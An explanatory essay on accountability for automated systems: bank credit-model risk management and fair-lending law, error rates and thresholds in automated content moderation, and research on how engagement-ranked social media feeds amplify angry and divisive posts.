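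Some politicians and state officials want stricter supervision. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to agentic AI, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). State bank supervisors now have their own examination questions and risk tiers for AI, which Pape described in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). These supervisors oversee about 79% of US banks, but most of the largest are national banks, which the OCC supervises.

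### Safe for the bank, wrong for the customer

Model risk management focuses on harm to the bank rather than to its customers. Advocacy groups made this point about SR 11-7 in a joint letter to regulators, published by the Lawyers' Committee (2021), a civil rights organisation. SR 11-7's definition of model risk included damage to a bank's reputation, which gave banks some reason to worry about mistreated customers. The newer SR 26-2 mentions only financial consequences, and the Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025.

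Wrongful refusals can cost a bank little. Wells Fargo first set aside $8 million for the homeowners it had wrongly refused, a sum that barely threatened the finances of one of the country's largest banks.

A model can also work as its builders intended and still treat people unfairly. If college default rates did help Earnest predict who would repay, validators could have confirmed that the variable improved accuracy and approved it, even though it marked applicants down because other students from their colleges had defaulted. Validators would have needed a standard other than accuracy to object, and in lending that standard has come largely from discrimination law.

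### The repeal of disparate impact in Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. For decades, a lender could also be liable for disparate impact under Regulation B, which implements the Act. The lender had to show a legitimate business need for a rule with such an impact, and could still lose if a less harmful rule would have met that need equally well. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral variable as a stand-in for race.

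Supporters of the repeal rely mainly on the wording of the credit law. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and they think this refers to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its rules. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but it relied on a phrase about "otherwise" making housing unavailable that the credit law lacks. Supporters also argue that fear of liability pushes lenders to adjust their results by race, which is itself discrimination.

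Opponents point to the Act's history. When Congress amended it in 1976, a committee report endorsed the use of an "effects test" borrowed from employment law. The Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, recognised that test the following year, and Congress has since amended the Act without rejecting it. In a comment letter to the CFPB, Better Markets (2025) stressed that wider access to credit benefits lenders and the economy as well as borrowers, but that is a policy argument and does not settle what the statute means. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and since 2024 courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a court could still reject the CFPB's interpretation.

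The OCC had already told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, so a bank's model with a variable like Earnest's could now pass both validation and a federal fair-lending examination.

State law fills part of the gap, because the federal Act lets states protect applicants more strongly. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted disparate-impact rules that cover lending, and Massachusetts used its own consumer-protection law in the Earnest settlement. Borrowers can also still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act.

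States have more trouble getting evidence from national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that states can sue national banks under state fair-lending law, but that a state attorney general cannot demand the banks' records without going to court. A state may therefore need to suspect a disparity before it can get the data that would show it. New York could analyse the Apple Card applications because Goldman's bank was chartered and supervised by the state.

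### Britain's named managers

SR 26-2 recommends that banks say who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016, puts individual responsibility into law. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must give each one a written statement of responsibilities, so it has to deal with the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. Regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in his or her area and they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

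American regulators can punish individual bankers too. In 2020 the OCC announced a $17.5 million penalty against Wells Fargo's former chief executive over the bank's sales practices. But without a statement of responsibilities, regulators have to work out afterwards who was in charge of what.

The best-known British technology example concerns an IT migration at TSB, a retail bank, not an algorithmic decision. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which had problems immediately and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, and in particular that the bank had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready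 without checking them enough. A bank that accepts a vendor's claims about a credit model without adequate checks makes much the same mistake.

He had far more authority over the project than a safety driver has over a car's software, so he was not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. His fine was small compared with the £48.65 million that regulators had imposed on TSB a few months earlier, but a personal penalty can also damage a career.

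Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. That manager answers to regulators, and whether the manager has taken reasonable steps depends on what they expect. A manager who follows a validation routine that excludes refused applicants will therefore have a good defence when the model refuses people wrongly.

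## Why does automated content moderation keep making the same mistakes?

Many moderation mistakes recur because the software repeats a wrong decision across many posts and the platform has little reason to look for it. A wrongful removal costs a social media platform even less than a wrongful refusal costs a bank, because a single post earns the platform almost nothing, though the user may lose a business page or years of photographs. Platforms also make far more decisions than banks do. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary users' content in the EU, 81% of them by automated means, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

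### From upload to removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses three main kinds of software to find suspect content. Rate limits cap how fast an account can post or take other actions, which slows down bots. Matching software compares each upload with a bank of images, videos, links and texts that Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes exact or near-identical copies. Classifiers score each post on how likely it is to break a particular rule, and can also catch material that nobody has reviewed.

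The software removes a post that scores above the threshold. A post with a middling score may go to a queue for human moderators, which software sorts by how severe the suspected violation is, how likely it is and how fast the post is spreading. A removal can also count as a strike, and a user with enough strikes loses features or the whole account. When a platform suspects something as grave as child sexual abuse, it may close the account over a single image.

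A wrong entry in the matching bank can cause many wrongful removals. Meta once added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its bank by mistake, and the software then removed the cartoon from other people's posts. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board decided the case in 2022. Meta now says it re-examines an entry when its monitoring, which includes successful appeals, shows something abnormal.

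Classifiers can subtly repeat moderators' mistakes because they are trained on moderators' decisions. If moderators regularly mistake jokes between friends for hate speech, the classifier will learn to remove similar jokes.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose a classifier scores a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. The platform could choose among three thresholds:

| Minimum score for removal | Rule-breaking posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up | Precision |
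|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 5,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 96% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 catches another 1,500 rule-breaking posts but removes another 4,500 innocent ones. Anyone who picks 0.60 accepts three wrongful removals for each extra violation caught. That tradeoff might be reasonable for stopping terrorist recruitment but terrible for stopping mild insults.

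Moderators can soften the trade-off. The platform could let software remove everything above 0.95 and have people read the 9,800 posts that score between 0.60 and 0.95. But if its moderators can read only 3,000 of them, it must leave the rest up or let the software decide. The threshold therefore depends on the staffing budget as well as on views about free speech.

Senior executives make the biggest choices about thresholds, and users rarely learn what threshold applied to them.

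### YouTube without its moderators

When the pandemic kept many moderators away from work in spring 2020, YouTube had to make what it called "a choice between potential under-enforcement or potential over-enforcement" (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*), and it chose over-enforcement.

YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and reinstatements from about 41,000 to 161,000. YouTube reversed about a quarter of the removals that users appealed before AI replaced human moderators, and about half afterwards.

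These figures do not mean that half of all removals were wrong, because users appealed fewer than 3% of them and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4% of removals, which is closer to a minimum for the share removed wrongly. Comparing the quarters is more useful, because the extra 5.3 million removals came with 120,000 extra reinstatements. That is more than three times the first quarter's reinstatement rate, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

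YouTube limited the damage by mostly withholding strikes when no person had reviewed a removal and by assigning extra staff to appeals, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*. Instagram reported no appeals, and therefore no successful ones, for the same quarter because Meta had severely limited appeals, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

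### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta moved in the opposite direction in January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the company's estimate that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta decided to limit its proactive searches mainly to illegal and severe violations, wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones, and require more confidence before removing a post. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material as a result.

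By mid-2025, Meta had cut its weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*. The company had also loosened some of its rules on hateful speech, so some of the drop may have come from allowing posts it used to remove. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% reduction it had claimed earlier.

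Meta then published its first worldwide precision figures, which were just over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 they had reached about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Nearly one removal in ten was still a mistake, close to the low end of the December 2024 estimate.

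A platform can make far fewer mistakes while its precision, the share of removals that are correct, improves only slightly. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then cuts back to 400 removals, 40 of them wrong. Its mistakes fall by 73%, but its precision rises only from 85% to 90%.

The effect on missed harm is less clear. Engadget reported more violent content and harassment on Facebook soon after the change. Views of violent and graphic content rose again in 2026, to about 0.2% of all views on Facebook, but Meta attributed that increase to world events. Over the same period, views of nudity fell after Meta used large language models to find posts its older systems had missed. In early tests, such models cut error rates by more than 60%, according to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. Better software can therefore reduce both kinds of error,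 which moving a threshold cannot do. But it can also fail suddenly, as when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### What an average hides

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, and since early 2026 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first such reports, which cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy that rounds to 100% and a precision of 96%, but a recall of only 52%, which means its software missed almost half of the violations. Accuracy can still be that high because most posts break no rule.

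The template has not made the platforms' figures comparable. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos, so low that YouTube is probably measuring something different from the other platforms. In an EU database, X recorded nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution with all this data.

TikTok relies on software more heavily than Facebook does. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Its moderation staff for the region had shrunk by about 41% since October 2024. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for late 2025. If that rate still held, its software wrongly removed more than two million uploads in those six months of 2026.

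Averages can also hide differences between languages. Meta later restored 4.1% of everything its software acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025. For users' ordinary content on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1%. The rate in every language was above the overall figure, probably because that figure includes vast numbers of fake accounts, which few people try to recover. A low rate in a small language may also mean only that few users appealed.

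The subject of a post matters too, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU suggest:

| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Restorations per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 77% | 46 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

These figures are not error rates, because some restorations follow complaints from an earlier period and people may complain more readily about some rules than others. But they show why a single overall figure is a poor guide. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) warns that overall precision mostly reflects the areas with the most removals, such as spam.

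### Accounts closed over suspected child abuse

In February 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account for "harmful content". He had used Google for his email, photo storage and phone service. The New York Times reported the case in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

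Google reported him to the authorities, and the San Francisco police investigated and found no crime. He sent Google the police's conclusion, but the company refused to restore the account, even after the newspaper contacted it, according to EFF. A father in Houston went through almost the same thing that week.

Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* says that matching uploads against confirmed abuse images keeps its false positive rate "incredibly low". That is plausible for matching, but a photograph Mark had just taken could not have matched a known file, so a classifier had to assess it. An image of a naked child doesn't show whether a doctor asked for it. Google disabled 270,487 accounts over such material between January 2020 and June 2022. Even if 99.9% of those decisions were correct, Google wrongly disabled about 270 accounts.

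Similar accusations spread to Instagram and Facebook in 2025. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often over alleged child sexual exploitation, and that more than 500 contacted the BBC. One man took his case to journalists and recovered his accounts almost a week after the ban. Meta would not tell the BBC whether it had a wider problem, but a South Korean legislator said the company had acknowledged possible wrongful suspensions in her country.

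Complaints alone don't show how many of the bans were wrong, because guilty people also say they are innocent. Meta's precision figures don't show this either, because they measure content removals rather than account bans. In the first half of 2025, Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, nearly all automatically, and restored about 862,000 after complaints. Most of the closed accounts were probably fake. Child protection is a good reason to act quickly on a suspicion, but a platform can suspend an account immediately and still have a trained person check the evidence within days.

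### Myanmar and the posts that stayed up

Facebook's worst moderation failure was leaving up posts that spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Soldiers, nationalist monks and others published such posts for years, in a country where many people used little of the internet besides Facebook. In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

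A 2018 Reuters investigation found that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. Its software could not make up for the shortage. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Many people also typed in Zawgyi, a local system that encodes Burmese letters differently from the international standard, which made their posts harder for software to read. Researchers and activists had warned Facebook's staff about the danger since 2013, some in person at its California headquarters.

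Facebook commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which reported in 2018 that people had used the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this. In 2022, Amnesty International concluded that Meta knew or should have known that its ranking algorithms were spreading anti-Rohingya hatred, that the company had contributed to the abuses, and that it owed the Rohingya reparations.

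Myanmar's army planned and carried out the attacks, and nobody can measure how much violence the Facebook posts added. The staffing failure is easier to judge. Facebook increased its Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100 by the end of 2018 under public pressure, so it could have hired many of them earlier.

Moderation still has language gaps, even in rich countries. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a study published by the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, reports that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have no Danish-speaking moderators.

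### Extra review for prominent users

Meta has long used a programme called cross-check to reduce wrongful removals, but it gave the most protection to people who were already prominent. Meta gave posts by listed politicians, celebrities, business partners and others extra human review before removing them. The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021 that the list had at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In 2019 the footballer Neymar posted naked pictures of a woman who accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people saw them before Meta took them down.

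An extra review before removal makes sense when a mistake could silence a journalist during an election. But the Oversight Board found in 2022 that Meta's cross-check programme, which gave some users this review, mainly served the company's business interests. It also found that reviews took more than five days on average, and that the posts usually stayed up in the meantime. Ordinary users' posts were removed first and reviewed later, if at all.

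The Board asked Meta to separate users who needed protection on human-rights grounds from those who mattered to its business. Meta agreed to do so "wherever possible" but said that an absolute distinction would not always be possible.

### Who made the decision?

In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian woman's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed such pictures. The policy team had written the right exception, but the classifier did not apply it, and no moderator checked the post before it came down. The removal illustrates the problem of many hands, because each team could say it had done its job. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

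When a moderator does review a post, that person often works for an outside contractor and applies Meta's rules to posts that Meta's software selected. Moderators in this position control neither the rules nor the queue, but they can easily end up taking the blame for the system's mistakes, which Elish calls being in a "moral crumple zone."

The record of a removal can also omit a government's role. When an EU authority orders Facebook to act against a post, Meta first checks the post against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. It considers the law only if the post passes. The user may therefore think Meta acted alone. Meta now tells more users about formal government reports, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. In some countries it also restricts posts automatically to comply with local law. It imposed more than 27 million restrictions under local laws worldwide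 in the second half of 2025, and changes in that total were largely due to automated blocks in Indonesia.

Meta could name one person to answer for each rule's results, including the exceptions, the threshold and the contractor's work. That would resemble the statement of responsibilities that a British bank gives its senior managers.

### How much does scale excuse?

Platforms say some error is unavoidable at their scale, and they are right. People posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. No workforce could read them all, and any classification threshold will produce some errors. Meta stresses that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of these items.

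That percentage is flattering because it also counts content that nobody ever considered removing, such as holiday photographs. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the same quarter, which together is over half a million a day.

The errors also cluster, which scale does not explain. If a nudity classifier handles breastfeeding pictures badly, a midwife who posts them will keep triggering it and may collect enough strikes to lose her account, while most users never have a post removed. Testing by language and subject would reveal such clusters, and large platforms have more data for those tests than small ones.

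Some corrections even take less work per case as a system grows. Deleting one wrong entry from the matching bank would have protected everyone who posted the Colombian cartoon. In Mark's case, Google already knew which of its millions of accounts needed a second look, and it had the police's conclusion when it refused to reopen the account.

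## What goes wrong when a feed is ranked for engagement?

Platforms remove only a small share of posts and use software to determine who sees the rest. Most large platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to react to them. People react to posts that anger them as well as posts they enjoy, so their feeds can fill up with material they say they don't want.

### How the software scores a post

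A platform that lives on advertising wants people to keep using it. That goal is too vague to settle which of two posts should come first, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, so platforms use engagement as a stand-in. For each post it could show a user, the software estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers give each action a weight, and the post's score is

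score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

with one term for every action the platform counts. The highest score goes to the top of the feed. Machine learning supplies the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights.

In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, used internal documents to describe the points system behind the change. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

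Suppose Facebook could show a user either a friend's holiday photograph (post A) or a post insulting the voters of a political party (post B). Leaving the multipliers aside, the scores might look like this:

| Action | Weight | Probability for A | Points for A | Probability for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
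| Significant comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Score | | | 0.40 | | 0.95 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photograph as the insult, yet the insult scores more than twice as high. Removing one bad weight doesn't remove the incentive to provoke people. If Facebook stops counting angry reactions, the insult still outscores the photograph, 0.65 to 0.35, because most of its points come from comments. The weight of a comment would also have to fall below ten for the photograph to rank first.

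### What Facebook's staff found

Zuckerberg presented the 2018 change as a sacrifice. He said interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook, which they did. But comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In the company's tests, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

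Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN reported. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested various versions before launch.

Publishers and politicians soon adapted to the new weights. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Hagey and Horwitz reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and politics was growing nastier for other reasons too, but parties have little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

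*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the Washington Post, traces a long argument inside Facebook over how much weight to give the angry reaction. Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. An employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could bring in more spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation or toxic content. Staff proposed cutting the weight of the angry reaction that year, but the company decided against treating emotions differently.

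Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions from five to four in 2018, then to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the anger reaction to zero. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook could apparently have made the change years earlier without losing any engagement.

People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts overall. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger for this reason. But angry reactions clustered on the worst posts, where the extra weight could make a large difference.

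Ranking also undermined the work of Facebook's moderators. When the software flagged a post as possibly harmful, it could halve the post's score to push it down the feed. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, which made halving them practically useless. Even post B in the example would stay ahead of the photograph after its score was halved to 0.475.

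Some of these decisions reached Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Until spring 2020, Facebook boosted posts about politics and health if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on them. It stopped after early tests showed that removing the boost reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff" with the engagement measure.

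### What happens when researchers change the feed

Facebook's documents show how its staff saw the problem, but they can't establish how much ranking changes the people who read the feed. Researchers have run several experiments to measure that effect, and the results at first seem contradictory.

The clearest finding is that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier and more divisive tweets. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations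 (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. Some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, and more than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or in affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards people who support the other party.

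In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find such a change. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, their browser extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of the posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, though the margin of error was nearly as large as the effect.

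In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were already using it. Neither switch significantly changed partisanship or affective polarisation.

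### Why the results differ

One reason is that Milli and colleagues asked about feelings towards the other side straight after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. Anger at a tweet may fade within hours. In Piccardi's experiment, people shown fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but that difference had disappeared in the survey after the experiment.

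The studies also tested different changes to the feed. A chronological feed removes everything the ranking does, including the useful parts. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political content, as well as increasing content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Those effects may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues kept most of the feed as it was and moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

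It also matters whether the algorithm is being switched on or off. When Gauthier and colleagues turned on X's algorithm, people began to follow conservative activists it showed them, and they could keep seeing those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with an algorithmic feed, so three months without it may have come too late to undo its influence. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and X in 2023 was more political than Instagram.

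It is also easy to read too much into a statistically insignificant result, which means only that the study could not distinguish any effect from chance. Cunningham (2023) criticizes people who discussed the Facebook studies for spending far too little time on what the experiments added to existing knowledge.

None of these experiments could detect what happened in Poland. When researchers alter a few thousand feeds, politicians and publishers keep writing for the ordinary ones. Both kinds of feed therefore draw on posts shaped by the same incentive. Such an experiment would miss the harm even if ranking had made all political debate nastier.

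That gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the harm is large. The measured effects on individual readers are small, and a Facebook spokesman pointed out that some American political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The evidence that engagement ranking favours angry and hostile posts is much stronger than the evidence about how much it has changed society.

### Why nobody has to answer for a ranking

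Matthias's responsibility gap hardly arises here, because somebody at Facebook decided that a comment should count as much as 30 likes, and Zuckerberg personally considered proposals to change the ranking. In Bovens's terms, there is an actor but hardly any forum with the standing and the evidence to question that actor.

Readers can't easily act as that forum, because they don't notice what the ranking does. About three-quarters of the participants in Piccardi's experiment, including those with unaltered feeds, said the extension had made no difference to their experience. Someone who feels slightly colder towards the other party can't trace the feeling to a ranking formula, and has no decision to appeal against.

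The harm becomes visible only when someone compares large groups of people with different feeds. The platform can do this at any time, and Facebook did it constantly. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) observes that outsiders usually need the platform's cooperation and rarely get it. Researchers have used browser extensions to run experiments without permission, but these extensions could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

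Facebook also understated how heavily it weighted emoji reactions. In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that they counted "a little more than likes", when each counted as five likes. The public learned the true figure four years later from internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had taken when she left.

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, showing that a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Users still can't require the company to justify that weighting. The EU makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their ranking systems, and American plaintiffs have sued over addictive design, but neither the assessments nor the lawsuits give an ordinary user a way to question a feed.

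### Do people choose what they get?

Platforms commonly defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want, and some evidence supports this. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, participants rated the tweets in their ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. People also spend less time on a platform when they lose the ranked feed. But the defence is weakest for political posts, which cause the most concern. Participants in the audit rated the political tweets that the algorithm picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones.

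*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. Users followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among the posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote ones that ran against the user's values, with a correlation of −0.15.

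Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies tended to be to posts that ran against their values. A reply may be an objection, and if the software counts it as strong interest, it will show that person more posts like the one they objected to. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a second study, the algorithm matched Republicans' values slightly but still ran against Democrats'.

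Facebook's angry reaction created the same confusion. Merrill and Oremus reported that Zuckerberg once told users they could click it to show that they disliked something. But the software treated the click as a sign of interest, so anyone who took this advice was in effect asking for more posts like the ones they disliked. A click shows that a post provoked a response, but treating that response as a choice to see similar posts requires a further assumption.

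### Other ways to order a feed

An alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting each participant's twenty or so tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Choosing the less hostile tweets when a participant wanted several equally greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more from their own side. The study had few tweets to choose from, so a platform with millions might get a different result.

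Asking for approval has another weakness, which also affects chatbots trained on user approval. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans gave their views on six topics before and after reading a three-post feed. The feed of posts approved by readers' own political side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated its posts as more insightful.

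Another approach, often called bridging, promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test of this and related ideas. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension rearranged volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The researchers had assigned each of the 9,386 people they analysed to one of five new ranking methods or to a control group with the platforms' usual ranking.

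On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years on the long-run trend in the United States. The team tested ten outcomes, so one modest result could be luck, but the effect was in the same direction for all five methods, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

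Neither of the two methods that only favoured bridging posts had a significant effect on polarisation by itself. The two methods that did were one that favoured bridging posts and also pushed down insults and outrage, and one that added posts from credible news outlets with a range of political views. People with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the added news and a method that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

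Platforms could afford to rank feeds differently, because they seem to lose little use by doing so. Stray and colleagues found that daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had become so infuriating that people found a calmer feed a relief, though Stray says the team doesn't know the reason. In Piccardi's experiment on X, people with less hostile feeds spent less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because publishers and parties would then have a reason to write different posts.

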